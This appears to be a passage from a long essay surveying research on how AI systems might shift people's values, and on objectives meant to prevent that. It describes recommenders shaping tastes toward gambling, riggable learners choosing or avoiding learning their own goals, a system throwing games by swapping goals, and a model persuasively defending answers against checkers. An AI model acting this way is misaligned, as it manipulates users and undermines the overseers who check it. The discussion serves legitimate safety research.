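ParetoUD does permit some influence. In another of the paper's examples, Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could persuade them to do either. Taylor as they are now, Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may persuade them to take up either career. But the rule doesn't determine which one, so an AI could choose whichever suited its developer.

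The rule can also allow influence that leaves someone worse off by their own account. Making Charlie anxious about dehydration gets him to drink two units of water a day instead of one, but lowers his own rating of his days from −1 to −5. ParetoUD allows this because every possible Charlie would rather drink two units than one. The anxious Charlie would be anxious whichever amount he drank, so his anxiety doesn't affect the comparison. The rule never compares being anxious with having stayed calmer.

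### Ignoring rewards that come through a changed person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed removing a system's incentive to change people, without forbidding all effects on them. It calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify what would be good for it and easy to harm it through deliberate action. People's political beliefs may be an example.

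Imagine a diagram with a recommender's choice of video on the left and the user's clicks on the right. One arrow runs straight from the choice to the clicks, because people click on videos that suit them. A longer route runs from the choice to the user's tastes, and from those tastes to later clicks. Only the longer route gives the recommender a reason to control the user's tastes, and a path-specific objective cuts it. The usual objective is to maximise

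$$R(S_a, Z_a)$$

where *S* is everything the system may freely use, *Z* is the delicate part (here, the user's tastes), and the subscript means that both respond to the system's action *a*. The path-specific objective is

$$R(S_a, Z_{\bar a})$$

where *Z*<sub>ā</sub> is what the user's tastes would have been after some default action *ā*.

Suppose a gambling video would get one click today and give the user a taste for gambling that brings five more clicks next month. A cooking video would get two clicks today and leave the user's tastes unchanged. A recommender with the usual objective chooses the gambling video, six clicks to two. With the path-specific objective, it calculates next month's clicks as if the taste for gambling had never developed, so it chooses the cooking video, two clicks to one.

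Designers can set the default by simulating how the user would develop under a policy they trust, applying a rule for how tastes usually change, or freezing tastes as they are. The first is close to natural-shifts reward, and the last is a fixed objective. Designers have to rely on simulation or assumptions because experiments can't in general measure these effects over more than one step. Nobody can show a user the gambling video and also observe how their tastes would have developed without it.

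Even with the route cut, the system can still change people by accident. If the gambling video would get three clicks today, the recommender shows it for those clicks alone, and the user still develops a taste for gambling. This counts as an influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' broader sense, because the best policy changes the user.

The system can also take advantage of changes it didn't plan. Farquhar and colleagues describe a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A robot with a path-specific objective plans as though the person will stay on the path, so it goes the long way. But when the researchers made it act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake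 and then took the short way. Similarly, a recommender that had accidentally given someone a taste for gambling could then recommend gambling to them.

Farquhar and colleagues saw the same limit when they tried their method in the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues. Users' preferences drifted less than with ordinary training, and the recommender was about as accurate. But preferences still drifted because the simulation assumes that exposure increases interest, which makes them drift even when recommendations are random.

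The method is safe only if unintended effects are usually harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. Eight weeks of covert argument about basic income had a small effect, which fits this suggestion. But they also say that stability could fail if the content that most interests someone, given their present outlook, also radicalises them. A recommender would then radicalise people even though it had no incentive to do so.

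### Objectives that the system can't steer

An assistant that learns its objective from Alice may also influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied systems that act on their objective while still learning it. They call the learning process riggable if the system's choice of actions changes what it should expect to conclude about its objective.

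Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the first answer as a goal. A child whose goal is banking can earn 10 points, and one whose goal is medicine can earn 1. Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to 10 points and asking the father to 1, so the child asks the mother. The child is choosing a goal by choosing whom to ask, rather than learning which goal to adopt. Even if the child lost a point under either goal for asking the mother, the child would still ask her, since 9 is more than 1.

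A riggable system may also avoid learning. In a version the researchers simulated, the system loses 0.1 points per move and treats the two goals as equally likely until it has asked a parent. If it can predict that both parents would say "doctor", it never asks. It goes straight for the banker's money and counts this as 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9 points, though by the goal both parents would have given it, the score is −0.1. An assistant that expected Alice to refuse fast food could similarly avoid asking her.

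A learning process is uninfluenceable if the system's actions can reveal its objective but can't alter it. Let μ stand for the facts about the world and *h* for everything the system has done and observed. The probability that the objective is *R* must then take the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

so that *h* matters only as evidence about μ. The child's questions meet this condition if the parents are certain to agree and the child doesn't know on what. Asking either parent then only uncovers a fact.

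A system that can't change the probability of each goal may still be able to choose which goal it gets in which situation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. Each goal still has a 50 per cent chance, so the process is not riggable. But the system will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The no-influence constraint also allows this kind of manipulation, because it compares only probabilities. If Bob has an even chance of taking up chess or poker, an AI could keep those odds and still arrange for him to take up poker exactly when a casino would pay for it.

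Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a no-AI baseline. If developers tell a system to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope in an hour, it can write the goal itself. Telling it to pursue the goal that would have been there had they never switched it on removes its incentive to do so. For Alice, the objective would be whatever she would have asked for next year without the assistant.

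A serious drawback of this approach is that developers must settle a great deal in advance, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, a learning process that people can modify while the system runs is almost certainly riggable. Developers would lose the ability to correct a mistaken objective later, which many researchers consider an important safeguard. The assistant could also still change Alice as a side effect, though it would no longer benefit from her new wishes.

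### Penalising shifts in simulated feeds

Developers can also discourage changes in people's preferences without forbidding them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict, before deployment, how tastes would change under a new recommender.

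To discourage large shifts, they scored each recommendation by the user's current tastes, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, which stood in for having no recommender. The penalised recommender maximised the sum of all three. These are the totals when the researchers gave it full access to the simulated users:

| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes after a random feed |
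|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the system that planned ahead best satisfied users' current tastes, largely by shifting those tastes toward ones that were easier to satisfy. It did almost nothing to satisfy the tastes users started with. The penalty reversed this, and users' tastes stayed visibly closer to what they would otherwise have been. The improvement in the last two columns is unsurprising because the researchers had added those two scores to the objective. They had also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded.

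The first column is more relevant to whether a company would use such a penalty. Engagement fell by 30 per cent, or by 14 per cent when the recommender had to train on predicted users. The researchers call the loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising revenue might disagree.

In 2026, Kanwal and Tran proposed limiting how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences from a baseline, which they say should depend on a person's culture and stage of development. *ProRL* (2026), by contrast, trains recommenders to lead users towards an item chosen by the platform, through intermediate items they are likely to accept. Each step may be small enough to satisfy a limit on speed, and in that case only a limit on the total distance would prevent this. That limit would fail too if the baseline were reset at every step, for the same reason that such a baseline left Bob a conspiracy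 theorist.

### What counts as doing nothing

All these methods except a frozen default need an account of what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to supply. Nobody uses a random feed, and in the simulation it also shifted people's tastes, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders. A company's existing feed isn't a neutral baseline either. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) points out that a feed that underestimates someone's interest in a subject rarely shows them that subject, so it collects little evidence of its mistake. Correcting the mistake would count as influence when measured against that feed.

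The difficulty is greater for an assistant with a billion users and several rivals. Suppose five companies each serve a fifth of the population, and each assistant moves its users 10 points towards the same opinion. If one company switched its assistant off, its users would go to the other four and move 10 points anyway. Measured against that baseline, none of the assistants has any influence, though together they have moved everybody 10 points. A company whose assistant moved people only 2 points would violate the no-influence constraint, because its users would have moved 10 points without it.

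Comparing each assistant with a world that has no AI assistants would measure their joint effect. But no company could bring that world back by doing nothing, and it would become harder to imagine every year as AI changed people's schools, jobs and friends. Someone who had an AI tutor from the age of five would have no earlier adult self from which to predict how they would have turned out without it.

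Even with one user and one assistant, silence has effects. Someone who asks whether to stop taking a medicine and gets no answer may stop. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define, and argue that developers should be more cautious about influence where defining it is especially hard. That advice is sensible for a narrow product, but it would apply to almost everything a general-purpose assistant does.

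### Whether the baseline deserves any authority

Even if developers knew exactly how people would have developed without AI, they would still need a reason to defer to what those people would have wanted. Without her assistant, Alice's tastes would have depended on advertisers, her friends and luck, and none of these has obvious authority over what she should want. In rural India, women became less accepting of domestic violence after cable television arrived. An AI that had the same effect would break the no-influence constraint, and natural-shifts reward would still score it by the attitudes the women would otherwise have kept.

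The best defence of the baseline is that staying close to it is relatively safe, even if the baseline itself isn't good. Carroll and colleagues used it this way in the 2022 simulations. Nobody knows which changes are good, but a system that stays close to what would have happened anyway is unlikely to do anything terrible. This argument is reasonable for a video feed, whose users have plenty of other ways to develop, but much weaker for someone whose life is going badly and who has asked for help.

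Successful therapy changes how a patient judges things, so the no-influence constraint would prevent a therapy chatbot from succeeding. Natural-shifts reward would allow the therapy, but would score each exercise by the judgement of a patient who had stayed depressed and might see no point in it. A path-specific objective could reward the chatbot for pleasant conversations, but not for any benefit that came through recovery. Teaching raises the same problem, because a good history teacher changes what pupils care about as well as what they know.

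Developers could treat only some things as delicate, such as a patient's political beliefs, and let the system improve the patient's mood. Farquhar and colleagues accept that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical choice. An uninfluenceable objective could also include recovery from the start, since the system can't influence what its objective is but can still help achieve it. But in both cases somebody has to decide which changes in a person are improvements, and knowing how the patient would have fared without the system doesn't settle that.

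## Objectives that ask what people would want on reflection

One way to judge which changes in a person are improvements is to ask what that person would conclude with more information, more time and careful thought. The values they would hold under those conditions are their idealised values. An assistant that served Alice's idealised values would try to work out what she would want if she knew exactly what fast food does to her and had thought hard about how much its pleasures are worth, rather than simply obey the Alice who made the resolution or the Alice who now enjoys burgers.

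### Better-informed selves

The idea is older than AI. According to full-information accounts in philosophy, what is good for someone is what they would want for themselves if they knew all the relevant facts. In 1986 Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead.

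Reflective-equilibrium accounts, which John Rawls made famous, are based on consistency instead. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and revise one or the other until they fit. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes Giovanni, who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but acceptable to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child. He also sees no moral difference between the two cases, so he has to give up at least one of these beliefs. On this account, his idealised values are whatever he settles on.

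Lonnie's case is easier than Giovanni's because Lonnie already wants to feel better and is only wrong about how, whereas Giovanni has to work out what he wants. As Carlsmith points out, if people had a definite list of aims in their heads, an AI could just read it. But people have conflicting wishes, so they have to form their aims by reflecting, and there is no separate record to check the result against.

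### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version of this proposal for AI comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole, which it would predict under these conditions:

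| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| People knew more | They have the facts right, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond |
| They thought faster | They have worked through problems and arguments that would normally take them too long |
| They were more the people they wished they were | Desires they would rather not have count for less |
| They had grown up farther together | They have developed by living and arguing with one another, not alone |
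| The predictions converge | The AI leaves options open where the outcome depends on choices people haven't made yet |
| Their wishes cohere | The AI acts where people's wishes support one another |
| They would endorse the method | People's own reflective wishes decide which desires count, and can rewrite the procedure |

The third condition goes well beyond correcting factual beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, but he also believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he would be horrified by his decision once the hatred faded, his volition doesn't include the killing.

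Coherence differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a first step. Its main task would be to find out what kind of AI, if any, humanity would want, and it could then replace itself. If people's volitions were too chaotic to predict, it should shut down safely. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, warns that the proposal is much too difficult a goal for anyone's first highly advanced AI.

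### A target that the AI can't move

The formal counterpart is an objective that Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward. The system maximises the expected value of

$$R_{\theta^*}(\text{step } 1) + R_{\theta^*}(\text{step } 2) + \dots + R_{\theta^*}(\text{step } H)$$

where θ\* is the one evaluative state that developers treat as correct. It need not be a state that anyone has ever been in. Coherent extrapolated volition is one of their examples, and correcting people's choices for known biases is another.

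This seems to solve the problem of changing values, because θ\* is fixed, like the answer to an arithmetic problem. Persuading someone that 17 times 23 is 400 doesn't change the answer from 391. Similarly, nothing the assistant does to Alice in April changes what Alice as she was on 1 March would want after a specified kind of reflection, so the assistant gains nothing by soothing her. Arbital treats morality in a similar way, with what is right as a constant that follows from a person's extrapolated volition at a given moment and doesn't change when someone alters their brain.

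Idealised values also leave room for growth. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks building a powerful AI and telling it to promote glorious deaths in battle. Locking in their values would have preserved that ideal forever, but an AI that served the values they would hold on reflection might have let them outgrow it. Arbital rejects simply forecasting what people will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI would affect the answer. Forecasting what they would think without AI is no solution either, since people left alone might ruin their own minds. The objective might work even for converted Bob, since knowing more should undo any false beliefs.

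But an AI can still have reason to change people. If Derek would still choose poetry after full reflection, the best policy under this objective is to push him into a life he then hates. Carroll and colleagues use his case to show that privileged reward can move people away from the values it privileges. It also matters when developers record the state of mind from which reflection starts. If they record Alice's after ten years of soothing, the assistant has already shaped it. If they keep updating the record, the assistant again has a reason to influence what goes into it.

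### Two orders, two sets of values

The comparison with a sum holds only if the reflection has a single answer. When people learn facts, the order needn't matter. For two pieces of evidence *A* and *B*, an ideal reasoner's final confidence in a hypothesis *H* is

$$P(H \mid A, B) = \frac{P(H)\,P(A, B \mid H)}{P(A, B)}$$

which is the same whichever came first. No similar rule determines how an experience should change what someone cares about. Carlsmith's everyday example is meeting someone who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical job in Delaware. You move there with her, read Seneca and make new friends, and all of this affects what you come to value next.

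The order of a person's experiences could determine which of two stable sets of values they reach, as a constructed example shows. Nora is unsure how much weight to give distant strangers relative to her family and neighbours. On a scale from 0 (only her own people matter) to 1 (everyone matters equally), she starts at 0.5. She will spend one year working in a refugee clinic, which pulls her towards 1, and one year nursing her dying father, which pulls her towards 0. Each experience moves her halfway to its end of the scale if she is no more than 0.5 away from that end. If she is further away, she treats the experience as a special case and doesn't change her mind.

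| | Clinic first | Nursing first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After the first year | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After the second year | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After thinking through both years again | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| In the end | 1 | 0 |

Both Noras know the same facts and have had the same experiences, in different orders, yet thinking further makes them disagree more. Each could explain where the other went wrong. Someone who stayed equally open to every experience would reach the same view in either order, and nobody knows how often real people would reach different ones. But an AI that chose the order could choose the answer, much as the child in the career example chose a goal by choosing which parent to ask. Developers could avoid this by averaging over both orders, but that would put Nora back at 0.5, where she started, and neither Nora holds that view after reflection.

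### Choosing the conditions

Developers might hope that some conditions of reflection are right regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but no human brain could hold it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being says that the light performs a computation a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he knew as much. He still can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about, and it is unclear what further fact could settle the question.

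Even a single book raises the problem. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist deciding whether their ideal reflection should include the novel knows that they would approve of having read it, but that doesn't tell them whether it would enlighten or corrupt them.

Another option is to base the conditions for reflection on people's present attitudes, as Yudkowsky partly does by appealing to the people we wish we were. But AI can affect those wishes as well. Users of an affirming chatbot became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, and such a user might sincerely want to reflect in private with a patient machine rather than argue with neighbours. This option also protects attitudes about reflection from criticism, even though, as Carlsmith notes, people who learn that their favourite method of reflection would make them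 give up something they cherish can reasonably doubt the method instead.

Choosing the conditions for reflection by asking what people would choose after ideal reflection is circular, like choosing a voting system by using the best voting system. Requiring that people approve of the method they went through rules out very little, because effective brainwashing would also make its victims approve of it. Yudkowsky proposes working in steps. The AI first works out what people would think if they knew more, then what those better-informed people would consider wisdom, and so on. This avoids the circularity, but programmers still have to define the first step. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different starting definitions may lead to different stable results.

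Someone must also decide whose reflection counts. Arbital suggests everyone now alive, mainly because that is a simple line people could agree on. A reader replied that others could argue just as well for including everyone who has ever lived, or for weighting people by their current influence. Arbital also considers the possibility that 90 per cent of people would, even on reflection, accept a world in which they could own and hurt artificial minds. As a safeguard, it suggests a veto based on what the people who helped build the AI would want on reflection. This would give the builders a power that the proposal was meant to deny them.

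### When reflection undermines values

Full information includes where one's values came from, and knowing this could help people recover from AI influence. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Betty cares passionately about a cause but would drop it if she realised she had only wanted to impress a friend. Alice might react the same way if she learned that an assistant trained to please her had talked her out of worrying about her health.

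The trouble is that every value has causes, and many look unflattering. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that natural selection gave people values that helped them reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. They compare learning this to discovering that someone gave you a pill to make you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Philosophers have used such arguments against revenge, against favouring humans over other animals, and against morality as a whole.

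If people would accept one of these arguments on reflection, an AI that served their idealised values would have to accept it too. The revisions could be drastic. Dale and Saad suggest that an AI that learned to reject favouritism towards humans, on the grounds that such favouritism grew out of tribal instincts, might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family. An AI that responded acceptably to each argument might still go wrong over a series of them if it could choose which ones to look for. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether the arguments work, and some object that they would discredit far too much. But an AI's behaviour may depend less on whether an argument is sound than on whether the AI finds it convincing.

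Dale and Saad advise developers to err towards AIs that change their values too little, because a safe AI could become dangerous if it wrongly accepted an argument, and rightly accepting one would not make a dangerous AI safe. They propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only with wide agreement. To test it, researchers might invent evidence that evolution alone explains why people think early death is bad, then ask the members whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If at least one member refused, the parliament would do nothing and pass the test.

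Most people would want the parliament to refuse, however good the argument seemed. If so, they trust some of their present values more than the outcome of reflection, and an objective that follows only idealised values does not account for that trust.

### Checking the answer

Nobody can reflect for a thousand years to see where it leads, so an AI would have to estimate θ\*. Even if the AI can't influence θ\* itself, it can influence the estimate, because developers would have to base the estimate on what people say and do, and the AI affects both. If developers also corrected the estimate whenever people objected, training could reward the AI for making people object less.

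The most important results of such reflection would be the hardest to check. Yudkowsky measures the "distance" of a volition by how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. If the distance is long, the person would find the volition incomprehensible, and couldn't tell a profound moral discovery from a malfunction without relying on the AI's own explanation.

That is a poor way to check an AI. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports a study in which 72 consultants tried to validate answers from GPT-4. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers. GPT-4 is old, but newer models are more persuasive. In the debating experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

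Yudkowsky would rather the AI didn't argue with people or even show them its reasoning, so that they would develop their own philosophies. This would remove one source of influence but leave people with less to check, so he considers a "Last Judge", a single person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The judge may not be a good test either. Yudkowsky points out that Americans in 1800, including most abolitionists, would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, so a judge from that time might have vetoed real progress. According to Arbital, developers who look at the result will be tempted to override whatever they dislike, but if they don't look, they could miss a disaster.

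### Agreement, and caution without it

Defenders can reply that people's views may converge well enough on reflection in practice. Yudkowsky expects many disagreements to shrink because they rest on false beliefs, bad reasoning or impulses that people wish they didn't have. Hostile wishes also tend to cancel out, since enemies want opposite things, while the wishes of people who want everyone to do well add up. Arbital gives the example that people may never agree on pizza toppings, but nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips by an AI. Carlsmith accepts part of this reply. His possible reflective selves might want very different worlds, but hardly any would want to torture cats, so torturing cats would be a mistake for him almost whichever self he listened to.

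This argument is persuasive for catastrophes, but much less so for the everyday influence that gradually changes people's values. Alice's possible reflective selves probably agree that her assistant shouldn't lie to her about cholesterol, but they may well disagree about whether it should mention her old resolution when she orders dinner. Assistants make that kind of choice every day. We also have no direct evidence of how far idealised values would converge, because nobody has carried out the reflection.

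If people's reflective selves disagree, the AI could act more cautiously. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI should need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it.

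For Alice, developers might simulate 100 reflections under different conditions and let the assistant encourage a change only if 90 of them favoured it. This would block many bad changes. However, 100 slight variations on one method could agree because they share a flaw, so the assistant's caution would depend on which methods the developers chose. Doing nothing also has effects, as it does when the patient gets no answer about a medicine. In an addition to the same essay, Yudkowsky hesitated to build such rules in from the start, because requiring wide agreement would also make it harder to correct the programmers' first mistakes.

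### A long period of human reflection

People could also do the reflecting themselves. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then spend as long as it needed debating its values before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill wants a morally exploratory world that keeps its options open, according to *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, Reason's review of his 2022 book. The research organisation Forethought now publishes essays on a related idea, "viatopia", a society that is not ideal but is on course for a nearly ideal future. Yudkowsky similarly hoped his AI would provide emergency help and give humanity time to grow up.

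Letting people debate what they want has an advantage over computing the answer, because they would reach their conclusions by steps they could explain to one another, and later generations could reopen the debate. But the debate would need protection from all three ways AI changes values, and each is hard to block.

The first difficulty is that people may need AI to get the evidence they reflect on. To decide how to treat artificial minds, for example, they would need to understand systems too complicated to study without AI. Using AI in the debate would let them know more, but it would select and summarise much of what they knew. They might also lose practice in judging for themselves. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, asks whether professionals who use AI to help them reflect still develop their own expertise or slowly lose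 it.

Rewards would also keep changing during the reflection. If it lasted a century while AI did most of the work, each new generation might value hard work less, whatever the debate concluded. Countries that refused to wait for the reflection to end could gain wealth and power, so the others would need some way to restrain them.

Such reflection would take trusted institutions to set the agenda, teach the young and decide when the debate was over. The people who began it would die, and their successors would have learned their values partly from those institutions. Differences in attitude between East and West Germans outlasted the East German state by decades, so an early bias in the institutions might persist in people's values long after the institutions had been corrected.

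Evidence, rewards and trusted institutions shaped people's values long before AI existed, so no reflection could be free of them. A more realistic aim is to prevent any one AI system or company from controlling all three, and to keep early decisions reversible. Even then, people would use AI systems while reflecting, and those systems would need some other objective until the reflection is finished.

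Carlsmith suggests treating imagined reflective selves as advisers. He pictures a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and study whatever it likes, and he trusts it a good deal. He would trust it less if it built a civilisation of ghosts and developed ideas he couldn't understand, and he thinks the choice of whom to listen to would still be his. Alice's assistant could likewise tell her what she might conclude after long reflection and leave the decision to her. But such a prediction could sway her as much as any argument, and she couldn't check it, so whether the decision was really hers would depend on how the assistant had influenced her.

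## Telling acceptable from unacceptable changes of values

Few people would object if Alice's doctor, a novel or a week in hospital changed what she cares about, but many would object if an assistant soothed her until she stopped caring about her health. Developers who want an AI to influence people only in acceptable ways need a test to tell such cases apart, preferably one they can apply without knowing which values are correct.

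In *The Value Change Problem*, a 2023 essay series, Ammann argues that people's values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI increasingly affects which changes occur. An AI can therefore wrong people by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. Legitimacy here depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are good. Similarly, a government that won a fair election can be legitimate even if it governs badly.

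Preventing people from developing their values is easy to overlook because nobody is pushed towards different ones. Ammann explains it with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. A school that measures education by grades pays attention to what grades capture, and slowly loses the ability to notice that its pupils are becoming less curious. AI can make this worse. A human recruiter may meet an odd applicant and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities, but a system that screens by the firm's existing criteria rejects the applicant before anyone can learn from them. Ammann accepts that explicit measures are often useful, but objects that a society that arbitrarily keeps people from developing their values takes away an important freedom.

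### The person's own part in the change

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he can hear it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz but becomes obsessed within weeks as a recommender system offers one video after another.

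Ammann judges a change of values by how far the person determines it, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening. Daniel's change passes this test, Elsa's fails, and Finley's is somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley wasn't looking for anything either, and a platform that encourages compulsive viewing makes it harder to stop.

The test can be too strict, because some good changes can't be stopped halfway. A new parent, for example, can't slow down or reverse the change in their priorities. Ammann also admits that the test would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, since nobody could back out. On this view, protection against much worse changes justifies missing some good ones. Ammann offers the test only as a starting point, and says it needs more work in parenting and education, where children choose very little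 of what forms them.

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far and how fast a system may move people's preferences, and in education they would compare the system with a human tutor. Such limits would be easier to measure, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its legitimacy, because an excellent tutor may transform a pupil and a lie may change someone only slightly.

### Approval afterwards and beforehand

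A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, proposed judging nudges by whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2024) still defends this standard as a good though imperfect test of welfare. Suppose a canteen lists healthy dishes first because people tend to choose what they see first. The standard works well here, since a diner who wants a long life but gives in to temptation will probably be glad of the nudge.

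The test fails when an influence changes the values that people later use to judge it. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes two people who are deciding whether to adopt a child. The numbers show how highly each of them values the two possible lives:

| Person | When asked | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
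| Unhappy parent | Before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose a government nudges the first person into adopting. They come to love the child and are delighted, so the nudge passes the test. Yet the government steered them towards something they didn't want, knowing that they would come to want it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that people facing such a decision might be happy with either choice, in which case their later approval doesn't favour one over the other. Relying on later approval is a serious weakness when the test is applied to AI, because Alice, the converted Bob and Elsa all approve of what happened to them.

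Asking people beforehand as well would block that nudge, but it isn't enough. The unhappy parent prefers adoption both before and after it. But adopting lowers the value they place on their life to 12, when it would have stayed at 120 without a child. Approval at both times shows only that they rank life with a child above life without one, not how good they find either.

Requiring people to approve a change beforehand also rules out too many acceptable changes. When Diana is tired, she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her off the couch, and Anna might have refused to read anything that could make her a vegetarian.

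### Agreeing to become someone else

Approval in advance is also hard to rely on because, as L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014), experiences such as becoming a parent change what people care about in ways they can't foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that these experiences also teach people things they can't learn any other way, such as what it is like to fall in love. Reading other people's accounts is of limited help, because readers judge them by the values they have now.

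According to Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul's own answer is that living authentically partly means discovering how one responds to the consequences of one's choices, even if they bring hardship. A person can choose parenthood to find out who they will become. That may be a good reason to make the choice oneself, but if it also justified an AI in changing someone's values, it would justify any change.

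The philosopher Agnes Callard gives a more useful answer in *Aspiration* (2018). She argues that people can work rationally towards values they don't yet have, by acting on what she calls proleptic reasons. These rest on a partial, indirect grasp of something good. Daniel goes to jazz concerts because he suspects there is more in the music than he can hear. His reason can't be that he enjoys jazz for its own sake, because he doesn't yet, and he isn't going just to please his friend. He can agree to the final value without understanding it, because he can check at each step whether his suspicion is proving right.

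An AI could support this kind of aspiration. It could find Daniel recordings that are slightly too difficult for him, and stop suggesting them if he lost interest. But Callard's account helps less with changes that nobody was seeking, such as Finley's. How much it helps also depends on where the first inkling came from. Cults are good at giving lonely people a sense that something wonderful lies just beyond their understanding, and a persuasive chatbot might be too.

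### Hidden causes

In a fable by Aesop, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to fit what they think they can get. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the standard of justice if the available options have already shaped those wants. Keeping the grapes from the fox seems to do it no harm, but only because it has already given up on them.

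Looking at how a preference formed can therefore reveal a problem even when the person approves of the preference. But adjusting to circumstances is often wise. A runner who loses a leg and deliberately takes up chess isn't fooling herself. Elster called this kind of adjustment character planning, and didn't think it undermined a person's autonomy.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three accounts of the distinction between adaptive preferences and character planning in Elster's book and rejects all of them. The first is that adaptive preferences are merely caused, but character planning has causes too. The second is that adaptive preferences form unconsciously, but so does the desire for food or sleep. The third is that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas in character planning people's wishes about their own desires shape their preferences. Against this,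 Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient, who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If her wish to be obedient wins, it is hard to see the result as autonomous.

Colburn instead asks whether the influence is covert, meaning that the person can't be aware of its true explanation. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if it realised that it called them sour only because they were out of reach. The runner, by contrast, can say exactly why she took up chess and keep playing. *Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) proposes a different test, that character planning leaves people with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. But a cult's teachings may also be very coherent, so coherence may not be enough to make a change of values acceptable.

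The assistant's treatment of Alice is wrong largely because the influence is covert, and she might give up her new attitude if she learned where it came from. But an influence can be unacceptable even when it is open. For example, people who learn to value obedience because disobedience leads to prison may fully understand why their values changed.

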